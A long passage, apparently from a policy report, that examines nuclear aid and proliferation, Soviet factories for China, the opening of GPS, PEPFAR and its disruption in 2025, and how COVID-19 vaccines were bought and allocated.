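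In *Correspondence* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to the article. Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) blames a narrower group of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance: enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries that received IAEA technical aid for the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. If they are right, sending aid through an international agency does not remove the risk.

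Miller (2017) asked in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* whether power stations have the same effect. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme. The answer depends on the definition of an energy programme.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with one | Without one |
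|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% (4 starts in 780 country-years) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% (1 in 592) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |

On the first definition, countries with energy programmes were two and a half times as likely to seek a bomb before Miller allowed for their tendency to be richer and more industrial. After that adjustment, their odds were only 40 per cent higher, and the difference could easily have arisen by chance. An industrial economy multiplied the odds by about seven. Among 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, against three of the eight without.

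Miller's percentages imply only 15 programme starts in nearly half a century, so reclassifying a single country can change the result. When he left out Iran, whose power station was dormant when its weapons work began, even the simplest version of the link became much weaker. Miller accepts that so few cases cannot rule out a moderate effect, though most of his estimates pointed the other way.

Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller excluded research reactors, so neither CIRUS nor Dimona counts as an energy programme in his data. More than 20 of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Atoms for Peace provided mostly training and research equipment, so Fuhrmann's study is the closer test of what it shared, while Miller's is more relevant to countries now planning power stations.

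A problem for both studies is that governments that want weapons also have a reason to seek aid. Suppose aid has no effect. Of 100 countries, 10 want a bomb, and half of those will start a weapons programme with or without aid. Eight of the 10 seek and receive civilian aid, as do 18 of the other 90. Among the 26 countries with aid, four start weapons programmes, or 15 per cent. Among the 74 without aid, one does, or 1.4 per cent. Aid therefore appears to multiply the risk by 11.

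Sweden, for example, designed its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly as a foundation for nuclear weapons, so the ambition came before the reactors. Fuhrmann found in a separate study that suppliers also choose their customers for political reasons, and an ally under threat may both attract aid and want a bomb. Researchers can allow for known rivalries and past conflicts, but they cannot measure an intention that a government hides. Studies of nuclear aid also lack a natural experiment like the bombing and the budget cut that helped researchers isolate the effects of American aid in Italy.

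The statistics therefore leave the size of the effect uncertain. The individual cases are more convincing because they show that particular fuel, plants and designs were used in weapons work. They suggest that reprocessing and enrichment are the greatest dangers, and that research reactors are dangerous when they make large amounts of plutonium and nobody inspects them.

### Whether sharing also bought restraint

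Dependence on foreign suppliers can also hold a country back from building nuclear weapons. Miller suggests this is because outsiders are more likely to notice a weapons programme and the country has more to lose if they do.

On the first, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated progress 15 per cent of the time where the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent of the time where it did not. For example, in 1983 the CIA could identify no weapons programme in Iraq, which had no energy programme, and thought a bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq was soon working on enrichment in secret.

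However, foreign reactors also led American intelligence to raise more false alarms. It overestimated weapons programmes in 48 per cent of assessments of countries with such reactors, against 15 per cent for countries without them. Some of the gap may again come from selection, since a government determined to hide a bomb programme has reason to avoid a power station with foreign contractors on site.

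The second kind of restraint worked in Taiwan and South Korea, both of which had begun weapons programmes by the 1970s. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials thought they had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. Canada and the United States threatened to withhold reactors and fuel from South Korea if it went ahead with a reprocessing plant. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes later that decade. They also relied on the United States for their defence, and the fear of losing that protection may have mattered as much as the threat to their fuel supplies.

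Sweden had more freedom, and its case is in some ways better evidence. By the early 1960s its power reactors used American heavy water, which it could not use for military purposes without violating the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Swedish officials then found that reactors running on imported enriched uranium made more financial sense, although the fuel came with American inspections. Sweden's nuclear programme had been meant to keep the weapons option open, but it had made that option expensive. This was an important reason Sweden abandoned the bomb, though there were others.

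Suppliers did not always use their leverage. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in the late 1970s over its nuclear programme, then waived them when it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Leverage also weakens when a buyer can go elsewhere, as India did when France took over the fuel supply at Tarapur. American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean firms now build most of the world's power reactors, and 12 countries made fuel for the most common type when Miller wrote.

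## 1950 to 2025: Soviet aid to China, GPS and PEPFAR

The Marshall Plan, Atoms for Peace and the COVID-19 vaccines are the most often cited cases, and the United States led in most of them, so they may be unrepresentative. This section covers three less celebrated transfers that differ from them. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship, supplied China with whole factories in the 1950s. The United States opened the Global Positioning System (GPS), a military satellite network, to civilians everywhere. Since 2003 it has also paid for HIV treatment in poor countries that could offer it little in return.

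These three cases can show whether a pattern holds for other kinds of government, other kinds of goods and poorer recipients. They cannot show how often leading powers share, because the leader shared something in all three, and a state that keeps a technology at home leaves no programme to study.

### Soviet factories for China

In February 1950, a few months after Mao Zedong's Communists took power, China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance. The Soviet Union then agreed to help build what became known as the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. They were clusters of steelworks, power stations, coal mines and machinery plants, designed as copies of Soviet ones. Their total value was almost 46 per cent of China's 1949 output, according to Giorcelli and Li's *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2026).

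The Soviet Union gave China blueprints and its best machines, including blast furnaces that some Soviet steelworks did not yet have. By the Soviet count, about 5,000 Soviet specialists worked in China between 1952 and 1959. They taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and trained supervisors to plan production and control quality.

China had to pay for this aid. The Soviet Union charged world prices for the machinery and lent China $300 million, a tenth of what China had asked for. The loan covered less than 4 per cent of the projects' value. The transfer still counts as benefit-sharing, because Western countries were restricting trade with China and it could not have bought comparable factories from them. Some of the aid helped repair damage the Soviet Union had done itself. In 1945 and 1946 its army stripped factories in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, which cut steelmaking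 capacity there by at least half.

In return for the alliance, China let Soviet forces keep a naval base at Port Arthur and let Moscow take a half share in companies that extracted minerals in Xinjiang, though Moscow gave up both by 1955. In 1957 Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb, but it broke the promise in 1959 as the two governments quarrelled over ideology and foreign policy. In July 1960 it suddenly recalled its experts, who took their technical documents with them, and stopped delivering machinery.

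### What the interrupted projects achieved

Giorcelli and Li used the withdrawal to measure what the aid was worth. By 1960 China had built 304 steel plants under the scheme and started them up with old Chinese equipment while waiting for Soviet deliveries. Fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the machines, and the experts were also late, partly because their translators needed longer than planned to learn Chinese. Whether a plant had received its machines or training by July 1960 therefore depended largely on luck.

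Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou got the furnace and the training. Tangshan got the furnace but not the training, because the experts had to go home before they reached the plant. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and the Soviet Union never replaced it.

| What the plant had received by July 1960 | Number of plants | Steel output afterwards |
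|---|---|---|
| Machines and training | 98 | Above machines-only plants by 8% after 2 years, 19% after 20 and 49% after 40 |
| Machines only | 91 | Above plants with neither by 12% after 7 years, with no clear advantage after 20 |
| Neither | 115 | Mostly flat |

The trained plants serviced their furnaces before they broke down and tested the metal during production, which cut a 50-minute check to two minutes. They also set up research laboratories. When the Soviet machines became obsolete in the late 1960s, these plants were much more likely to replace them with modern ones, even though China was then largely closed to foreign technology. In Giorcelli's earlier study of Italian manufacturers, too, the gains from training kept growing for longer than the gains from machines.

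The figures come from the plants' own reports, and managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li argue that these internal reports were more reliable than published statistics because others in the industry checked them. The three groups also had similar output and staffing before the aid arrived. But the comparison cannot show what China as a whole gained. Giorcelli and Li cite other research which found that counties hosting the projects later suffered from specialising too narrowly.

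Moscow's decision did the most harm to the plants still waiting for training in 1960. About two-thirds of the 304 plants never received this training, which turned out to be the more valuable part of the aid.

### GPS and the cost of one more user

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver measures how long the signals took to arrive and calculates its distance from each satellite. It needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error in its cheap clock. Receivers send nothing to the satellites, so another million users add no load, which makes the signal a non-rival good. American taxpayers cover the fixed cost of the satellites, and users buy their own receivers.

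In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later President Ronald Reagan's administration offered the world's airlines free use of GPS once it was ready, which took until the mid-1990s. The US armed forces kept a more precise, encrypted signal for themselves.

They also deliberately degraded the civilian signal to stop hostile forces from using GPS, as Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000) explains. This feature, called selective availability, worked mainly by disturbing the satellites' clock signals. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error of a third of that time shifts a measured distance by 100 metres. With the feature on, civilian positions were accurate to about 100 metres. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) gave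 an expected accuracy of 12 metres, 95 per cent of the time, with it off.

President Bill Clinton switched off selective availability at midnight on 1 May 2000, four years after promising to do so. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) presented the decision as a way to bring the benefits of government research to civilian and commercial users. Commentators at the time suggested other motives. Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) listed several, including undercutting a planned European rival. The United States gave up little security, because its forces had by then developed ways to deny the civilian signal in a particular region.

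GPS did better than the Marshall Plan or Atoms for Peace on two of the five questions. Anyone with a receiver could use it without signing anything, including people in hostile countries. It did worse on speed, since 17 years passed between Reagan's offer and an undegraded signal. The United States kept full control of the system.

That was enough to make other governments spend billions on their own systems. The European Union approved its Galileo network in 2002 over the Pentagon's objections and began offering services in 2016. China completed its global system, BeiDou, in 2020. Russia has GLONASS, which the Soviet Union began, and India and Japan have regional systems. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be built without selective availability, but by then its rivals were committed to their own systems. The duplication has helped the public,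 because most phones now combine signals from several systems to get a more accurate position.

### HIV drugs before 2003

By 1996 doctors in rich countries could control HIV with a combination of antiretroviral drugs. The pills were cheap to make, but a year's treatment cost more than $10,000 because patents kept competitors out. In the late 1990s the US government pressed South Africa to change a law that would have allowed cheaper medicines, and 39 drug companies sued to block the law. The US government backed down in 1999. In early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year, and later that year the companies dropped their lawsuit.

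In the early 2000s about 40 million people had HIV, 25 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. More than 3 million people were dying of AIDS each year. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that more than 4 million Africans needed AIDS drugs immediately and only 50,000 were getting them. He proposed the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), and Congress authorised it that May.

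Effective treatment had therefore existed for seven years before the United States made a large effort to share it. By then, prices had already fallen enough to make mass treatment affordable, and activists and Indian manufacturers had done more to lower them than the US government had.

### What PEPFAR gave and how many lives it saved

Congress has appropriated more than $130 billion for PEPFAR, including contributions to the Global Fund, an international body that finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. KFF's *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) puts annual funding at $1.9 billion in 2004 and $6 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 0.02 per cent of American output, compared with 1.2 per cent a year for the Marshall Plan. In 2024 PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.6 million people, about two-thirds of all people on HIV drugs worldwide.

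The programme reports that it has saved 26 million lives. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, uses a simple calculation to estimate that the programme has recently saved about 1.6 million lives a year, at a cost of some $3,900 each. People with untreated HIV survive for a median of about 12.5 years, so roughly 8 per cent of the 20.6 million people on treatment would die each year without it. The estimate assumes that nobody else would have paid for the drugs.

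Another method compares changes in death rates between countries that receive aid and similar countries that do not. If the rate falls by three per 1,000 people in the first group and by one per 1,000 in the second, the method credits the programme with the difference, two per 1,000. *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief* (Gaumer, Luan and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on 157 countries. The Center for Global Development converts the paper's results into 2.9 million lives saved a year, but advises treating that figure with great caution. Other researchers reduced it to about 1.4 million, because small countries with very high infection rates may account for much of the result.

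*The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* (Crown, Stenoien and colleagues, November 2026) gives a much larger estimate, attributing 84.6 million averted deaths from all causes to the programme between 2004 and 2022. That includes 7.3 million in 2022, more than double the number of people AIDS was killing worldwide each year in the early 2000s. Better clinics may have prevented deaths from other causes too, but the countries with the worst epidemics in 2003 also had the most room to improve without American help. An estimate of about 1.5 million lives saved a year is easier to defend, since two different methods give roughly that number. Even at that rate, PEPFAR has probably saved more lives per dollar than anything else a leading power has shared on this scale.

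### The coalition behind PEPFAR

PEPFAR had an unusual mix of backers, including evangelical Christians, AIDS activists, Black members of Congress and a conservative president, and the House of Representatives passed the original law by 375 votes to 41. Each group could find something it wanted in the terms. Congress directed 55 per cent of the money to treatment. Until 2008, it also required a third of prevention spending to promote abstinence before marriage, a condition that reflected American religious politics more than the epidemics in Africa.

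The coalition behind PEPFAR held for two decades, then weakened when the programme became part of the American dispute over abortion. In 2024 Congress renewed PEPFAR's authorisation for only one year, but the programme remains in permanent law and can continue as long as Congress funds it.

### The disruption of 2025

Funding from Congress did not fully protect PEPFAR. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid, and a stop-work order then halted HIV services, including the supply of drugs. A waiver on 1 February let treatment and testing resume, but it allowed preventive drugs only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. Many clinics had trouble getting permission to restart or getting paid. The administration also dissolved USAID, the aid agency that had managed 60 per cent of PEPFAR's bilateral funds. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*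 (2026) found that the government had cancelled 71 per cent of the 379 USAID global health awards it identified as including HIV work.

Donor governments' HIV funding fell by a quarter in 2025, to $6.2 billion, because the United States gave less, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). The number of people on PEPFAR-supported treatment fell by a combined 3.7 million across 31 countries, according to provisional data in the Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs*. South Africa accounted for 2.9 million of that fall, though its own government may have supplied many of those patients with drugs. Treatment recovered faster than many people had feared, and by the end of the fiscal year the worldwide total was 20.5 million, almost the same as in 2024.

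Deaths were therefore probably well below the 200,000 a year that a simple forecast implied in March 2025. Prevention suffered more. PEPFAR tested 67 million people, down from 84 million, and a survey of almost 170 organisations found that more than 1,700 service sites had closed. Missed tests and new infections may not lead to deaths for years. The State Department says it cut spending by 30 per cent while preserving essential care, but Health Policy Watch's *Researchers dispute US government’s upbeat data about PEPFAR’s impact on HIV* quotes researchers who found substantial disruption across PEPFAR's services.

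The administration is now replacing the old programme with agreements between the United States and individual governments. It had signed 34 by July 2026, according to aidsmap's *New US HIV agreements leave civil society and key populations*. Washington planned to pay the full cost of drugs and front-line health workers in 2026 and less each year afterwards. In Zambia it appears to have tied health money to access to minerals (Green, 2026, *Key PEPFAR official resigns*). PEPFAR's chief science officer, Mike Reid, resigned in April over the deals' transactional nature. In July, as HIV awards from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were expiring, an official at the agency told CNN that it felt "like the end of PEPFAR".

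One part of the programme is growing. The United States and the Global Fund plan to provide lenacapavir, a preventive injection given twice a year, to 3 million people by 2028. South Africa's national programme gave its first dose in June 2026 (Kraus and Andre, *Ending AIDS is within reach*, 2026), about a year after American regulators approved the drug for prevention. By comparison, Africans waited seven years for a serious American effort on treatment.

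### What recurs from the better-known cases

Democratic and authoritarian governments have both withdrawn aid suddenly. The Soviet Union recalled its experts from China in 1960 because of a quarrel with Beijing. The United States ended Lend-Lease in 1945 and froze PEPFAR in 2025 without giving recipients a say, although they had done nothing new to provoke it. Elections and a free press did not prevent either American decision, but Congress kept money available for PEPFAR, which no Soviet institution could have done for aid to China.

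Recipients who expect this try to protect themselves. India chose a reactor that ran on its own uranium, and Europe and China launched their own navigation satellites. Training can also protect recipients, since Italian managers and Chinese engineers kept what they had learned after the money ended or the teachers left.

Rivalry with another power explains much of the Marshall Plan and of Soviet aid to China, but little about PEPFAR, since no competitor was offering Africa HIV treatment on that scale in 2003. A leading power can evidently help people who have little to give back, and keep doing so under presidents of both parties, at least when the cost is a tiny share of its income and strong groups at home support it. GPS spread more widely and came without conditions, but each extra user cost the United States nothing, and its armed forces kept the better signal.

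## 2020 and 2021: how COVID-19 vaccines were bought, withheld and allocated

Unlike the GPS signal, which any number of people can use at once, COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in early 2021, and a dose given to one person was not available to another. Manufacturers had made about 11 billion doses by the end of that year, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*, enough to give two each to 5.5 billion people. The worst of the shortage therefore lasted about a year, during which how soon a country received doses determined how many of its people were protected.

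### Why doses were scarce

Vaccine makers needed one plant to produce the active substance and usually another to put it into vials. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) explains that they built these supply chains from scratch by converting factories and finding suppliers for parts that nobody had needed in such quantities. An executive at a maker of disposable bioreactor bags, which hold the vaccine substance during production, said in May 2021 that customers were reporting waits of 10 to 12 months. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a plant that waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials it used to get within one. Skilled staff were also scarce, so American officials sped up visas for foreign engineers and asked to borrow 16 military personnel for quality control.

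Mistakes made the shortage worse. Workers at a plant in Baltimore mixed up ingredients from two vaccines, and the plant shut for four months. About 300 million doses made there were wasted because they were contaminated or expired. Those doses could have vaccinated almost 250 million people, since one of the two vaccines needed only one dose.

Companies also had little commercial reason to build enough capacity to supply the whole world at once, because much of it would stand idle after the pandemic.

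### Operation Warp Speed and the rush to buy

A company normally waits for the results of its final, largest trial before it invests in mass production, because most experimental vaccines fail. Governments that wanted vaccines quickly had to persuade companies to invest while the trials were still running. They used advance purchase agreements, which are contracts that reserve doses before a vaccine is approved or made.

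The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. By the autumn it had contracts with developers for at least 100 million doses of each of six vaccines. Bown puts the value of these contracts in 2020 at $18 billion.

The terms varied. Moderna, a start-up that had never brought a product to market, got a contract worth $1.5 billion in August 2020. The US government would pay $12.25 a dose for the first 100 million, plus $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January, which they did on 18 December. Pfizer agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, but the US government owed nothing until regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer's partner BioNTech received €475 million from the European Union and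 the German government for trials and factories.

The United States and Britain made the first advance purchases in May 2020, both for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, according to Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Vaccine Purchases*. By the end of that summer, Britain, Canada and the EU countries had reserved more than enough vaccine for their entire populations. The table uses totals that the Center for Global Development published in early 2021, divided by population. Most of the vaccines needed two doses.

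| Buyer | Doses reserved | Doses per person |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 235 million | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | 357 million | 5.3 |
| European Union | 1,685 million | 3.8 |
| United States | 1,100 million | 3.3 |

Other counts are higher, perhaps because they include options to buy more doses. In November 2020, The Economist's *Rich countries grab half of projected covid-19 vaccine supply* put Canada's total at ten doses per person.

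These governments did not expect to use everything they had ordered. A government that thinks each vaccine has a 50 per cent chance of failing needs five contracts to be 97 per cent sure that at least one will work. If all five work, it has five times what it needs. According to *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic*, buyers overestimated the risk of failure and so bought too much.

The precaution left fewer doses for other countries. CSPI's *A Glimmer of Hope for Equitable Global Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that countries with 14 per cent of the world's population had reserved 51 per cent of the doses on offer from 13 manufacturers. The most successful early vaccines were the hardest for poorer countries to get. Pfizer and BioNTech committed 67 per cent of their doses to high-income countries and Moderna committed 80 per cent, according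 to *Which roads lead to access?*.

A large order did not guarantee early delivery. When COVAX announced its first allocations in early 2021, fewer than 3 per cent of Canadians had been vaccinated, although Canada had bought more doses per person than any other country (Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update*). Canada had no plant making the vaccines it had ordered, and the countries with such plants had arranged to receive doses first.

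### How a contract moved a buyer up the queue

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, lets the US government attach a priority rating to a contract. The contractor must fill rated orders before unrated ones and pass the rating on to its suppliers, who must do the same.

Suppose an Indian vaccine plant orders filters from an American manufacturer in January, and an American vaccine plant orders the same filters in March with a priority rating. If the manufacturer cannot fill both orders on time, it must fill the American order first. It may not charge the American plant extra, and the Act protects it from a lawsuit over the late delivery to India. Exporting the filters remains legal, but the Indian plant has to wait.

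Priority-rated vaccine orders displaced American customers too. One forced Catalent, a contract manufacturer, to break its agreement to bottle a drug for thyroid eye disease. Pfizer refused a rating in July 2020, then had trouble getting supplies, possibly because its competitors had priority. It asked for help and received a rating in December.

Foreign manufacturers and leaders, including President Emmanuel Macron of France, accused the United States of banning exports of vaccine ingredients. The Associated Press repeated the claim in an investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *COVID-19 vaccine inequity* (2021). Bown calls the claim incorrect, and American companies did continue to supply Indian vaccine makers. But a factory missing a necessary part could not run, whether the cause was a ban or a long delay.

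The US government also secured the finished vaccines. Under its 2020 contracts it owned the first doses that companies made in the United States, so it did not need to ban their export. Britain had a similar arrangement with AstraZeneca, whose chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said in January 2021 that the British government had signed three months before the EU and had insisted that doses from British plants go to Britain first.

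Priority contracts also hurt the United States. Bown argues that companies built up production in Europe partly because they did not know when their American plants would be free to export. The United States made more of the leading Western vaccines than anyone else in early 2021, but by the end of the year it had produced about 1 billion doses, compared with 1.6 billion in India and more than 2.5 billion in Europe. More than half of the American doses eventually went abroad.

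### Europe's export licences

The EU had relied on contracts that did not give it the same priority. After AstraZeneca cut its planned deliveries, the EU began requiring licences for vaccine exports at the end of January 2021. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* allowed a member state to approve a shipment only if it did not threaten deliveries that manufacturers owed the EU. Shipments to 92 poorer economies and through COVAX were exempt.

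In March 2021 the EU tightened its test for approving vaccine exports. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/521* (2021), the European Commission objected that European plants were supplying countries that restricted their own exports, by law or by contract. Officials now had to consider whether the destination country restricted its exports, and whether it had a higher vaccination rate or a milder epidemic than the EU.

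In practice the EU remained a large exporter. Its members had approved more than 2,700 export requests by 12 October 2021 and refused one, according to EEAS's *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021). The refusal stopped 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, the Business Recorder reported. This single refusal may understate how much the controls limited exports, because companies have no reason to request licences they expect to be denied. Still, by late November the EU had exported more than 1.3 billion doses, over half of its production (EEAS's *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021)). Many went to other rich countries, and Japan alone accounted for almost a third of the doses licensed by mid-October.

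### India's halt

India's restrictions did much more harm to poor countries, because so many of them depended on one company, the Serum Institute of India. The institute, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, had agreed to produce at least 1 billion doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. Its contract with COVAX covered 64 lower-income economies, including India.

In February 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the Serum Institute's chief executive, told other governments that the company would serve India first, as Fortune (2021) reported. In late March, as a second wave of infections spread, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. By then COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Serum Institute. It had expected another 40 million in March and up to 50 million in April, according to Gavi's *COVAX updates participants on delivery delays for vaccines* (2021).

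The Irish Times reported that the halt could last two to three months. *Gavi seeks clarity as India eyes resuming export of COVID-19 jabs* (Ravelo, 2021) reported that Gavi was still trying to find out in September when exports would resume. Shipments to COVAX did not restart until late November. The shortage left COVAX's allocation group with little to allocate. Bruce Aylward, a senior adviser at the World Health Organization (WHO), said that at one meeting in mid-2021 the group had no AstraZeneca, Pfizer or Johnson & Johnson doses to hand out.

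Poonawalla argued that India was doing what the United States and Europe had already done, and Fortune (2021) agreed that he had a point. India also had a stronger excuse than most, since its hospitals were facing a deadly surge and it had exported and donated vaccines earlier than many richer countries. But its government had done less to prevent the shortage. Bown notes that India offered its vaccine makers no subsidies until April 2021, almost a year after Operation Warp Speed began.

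### How COVAX was meant to work

Three organisations led COVAX. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, bought the vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) invested in developing them, and the WHO set the rules for allocating them.

COVAX was meant to pool risk. A country that signed with one manufacturer might end up with nothing if that vaccine failed. If many countries bought a wide range of vaccines together, each could have a share of whichever ones worked. COVAX aimed to have 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

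Richer, "self-financing" members of COVAX paid for their own doses, partly up front. Ninety-two low- and middle-income economies received doses through a fund, the COVAX Advance Market Commitment. The fund raised more than $9.7 billion, mostly from donor governments, according to *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*. COVAX originally planned to split the doses about equally between the two groups.

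Under WHO's *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility* (2020), every country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 per cent of its people. The first doses, enough for 3 per cent of the population, were for health and care workers. After the 20 per cent stage, countries facing a greater threat could get more. Seth Berkley, Gavi's chief executive, told Health Policy Watch that the 20 per cent figure was based on health workers making up about 3 per cent of the world's population and elderly people 17 per cent.

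Giving every country doses for the same percentage of its population did not protect all countries equally. Doses for 20 per cent would cover everyone over 65 in a young country such as Nigeria, with some to spare, but not in Japan. The rule did have the advantage that a rich country could see what it would get in return for joining.

### Why rich countries bought outside the pool

COVAX let its self-financing members sign their own contracts with manufacturers and encouraged them to treat the pool as insurance. A simple example shows why a rich country would do so and how this left other countries worse off.

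Imagine one rich and one poor country, each with 10 million people. Two companies are each developing a vaccine that has an even chance of working. If a vaccine works, its maker can produce enough in the first six months to protect 10 million people. The countries can share everything through a pool, or the rich country can pay both companies for first claim on their output.

| Vaccines that work | Chance | People protected with a pool | People protected if the rich country buys first |
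|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | Rich 10 million, poor 10 million | Rich 10 million, poor 10 million |
| One | 50% | Rich 5 million, poor 5 million | Rich 10 million, poor none |
| Neither | 25% | None | None |
| Average | | Rich 5 million, poor 5 million | Rich 7.5 million, poor 2.5 million |

When the rich country buys first, on average 2.5 million more of its own people are protected and 2.5 million fewer in the poor country. It has reserved enough vaccine for twice its population, but buying first causes this harm even if it doesn't want the surplus. The pool offers it no better protection against failure, since it can afford contracts with both companies.

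The poor country lacks the money to copy this strategy. COVAX had the same problem. It met its 2020 fundraising target of $2 billion but needed at least another $4.6 billion in 2021 to buy doses, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. By the time it could sign large contracts, others had already reserved much of the early supply. Mariângela Simão, a WHO official, told the Pulitzer Center that the separate deals were "a danger in a way" to the plan, but many were under negotiation before COVAX was ready. Banning them might have kept rich countries and their money out of the pool.

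Some countries used both routes. Canada was due to receive 1.9 million doses from COVAX's first round, although it had reserved enough elsewhere to vaccinate its population several times. It had paid for the COVAX doses and was entitled to them, but they came from a shared supply, and many other members had no way to get doses elsewhere.

### What COVAX delivered in 2021

Britain began mass vaccination on 8 December 2020 and the United States on 14 December. COVAX's first shipment, 600,000 doses from India, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began. That was a short wait compared with the seven years for HIV drugs.

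COVAX had expected to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered only about 38 million, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. By early April, more than 700 million doses had been given worldwide, and low-income countries had received 0.2 per cent of them. About one person in four in high-income countries had received a vaccine, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries. By July, the vaccination rate was 55 per cent in the United States and 1 per cent in poor countries.

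In June COVAX still had contracts for 2.155 billion doses in 2021, slightly above its target. Gavi (2021) told its board that at least three-quarters of the supply would now go to the 92 subsidised economies, because that was where the need was. But by early autumn COVAX had supplied only 261 million doses, including 110 million donated by richer countries, and expected to have about 1 billion available by the end of the year (Gavi).

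COVAX had delivered more than 1 billion doses by mid-January 2022, about half its target for 2021. More than 870 million of those doses went to the subsidised economies. Gavi (2022) says that COVAX made enough doses available to beat its original goal of covering 20 per cent of their populations. But at two doses per person, the 870 million delivered would cover only 435 million people, or about 11 per cent of the nearly 4 billion who lived there.

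By the end of 2021, roughly three in four people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX was the main or only source of vaccine for an estimated 57 countries, and many of them would have had almost no doses without it. But most of its first billion doses arrived in the last months of 2021, after richer countries had offered vaccines to nearly all their adults.

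### Whether governments may put their own citizens first

Rochelle Walensky, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gave the best-known defence of national priority in May 2021, when she said Americans had a responsibility to "put on our own oxygen masks before helping others". A government answers to the citizens who elect and fund it, and few voters would accept their parents dying so that it could treat everyone in the world alike. But an aeroplane has a mask for every passenger, whereas vaccines were scarce in early 2021, so doses given in one country delayed vaccination in others.

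Another defence is that early buyers helped to create the supply. Governments paid for research and factories and in many cases bore the full financial risk of failure, according to the OECD. Berkley, whose own organisation was competing with these buyers, said advance orders were necessary to get manufacturers to invest.

In the example of the two countries, suppose the rich country's payments allow each company to protect 15 million people instead of 10 million. The poor country's average then rises from 2.5 million people to 5 million, the same as it would have received from the original pool. But if the rich country had put the same money into the pool, the poor country's average would have been 6.25 million. Early purchases may therefore have left poor countries no worse off than if rich countries had paid for nothing, but worse off than under a shared effort. The defence of early purchases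 is stronger for Moderna, which received public money before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked, than for the American purchase from Pfizer, for which the government paid nothing until delivery.

Critics objected most to the order in which people were protected. By the end of January 2021 more than 90 million people worldwide had received a vaccine, but only 25 of them, excluding participants in clinical trials, were in sub-Saharan Africa (*Relational solidarity and COVID-19*). The BMJ's *The race for covid-19 vaccines* (2021) called it morally reprehensible that health workers in one region could be fully protected while those in another were not. If health workers made up 3 per cent of the world's population, giving each of them two doses would have taken about 470 million doses. The world had used more than that by early April, so it could in principle have protected every health worker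 by the spring and still had over 200 million doses for others at high risk.

Instead, rich countries moved on to vaccinating younger and healthier people at home. In March President Joe Biden promised that every American adult would be eligible by 1 May. *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update* (Taylor, 2021) reported that by August a few wealthy countries were planning booster shots and Israel was already giving third doses to people with weak immune systems. A third dose is easy to defend on medical need when a patient's first two have not worked, but vaccinating a healthy teenager before a nurse on a COVID ward abroad is harder to justify.

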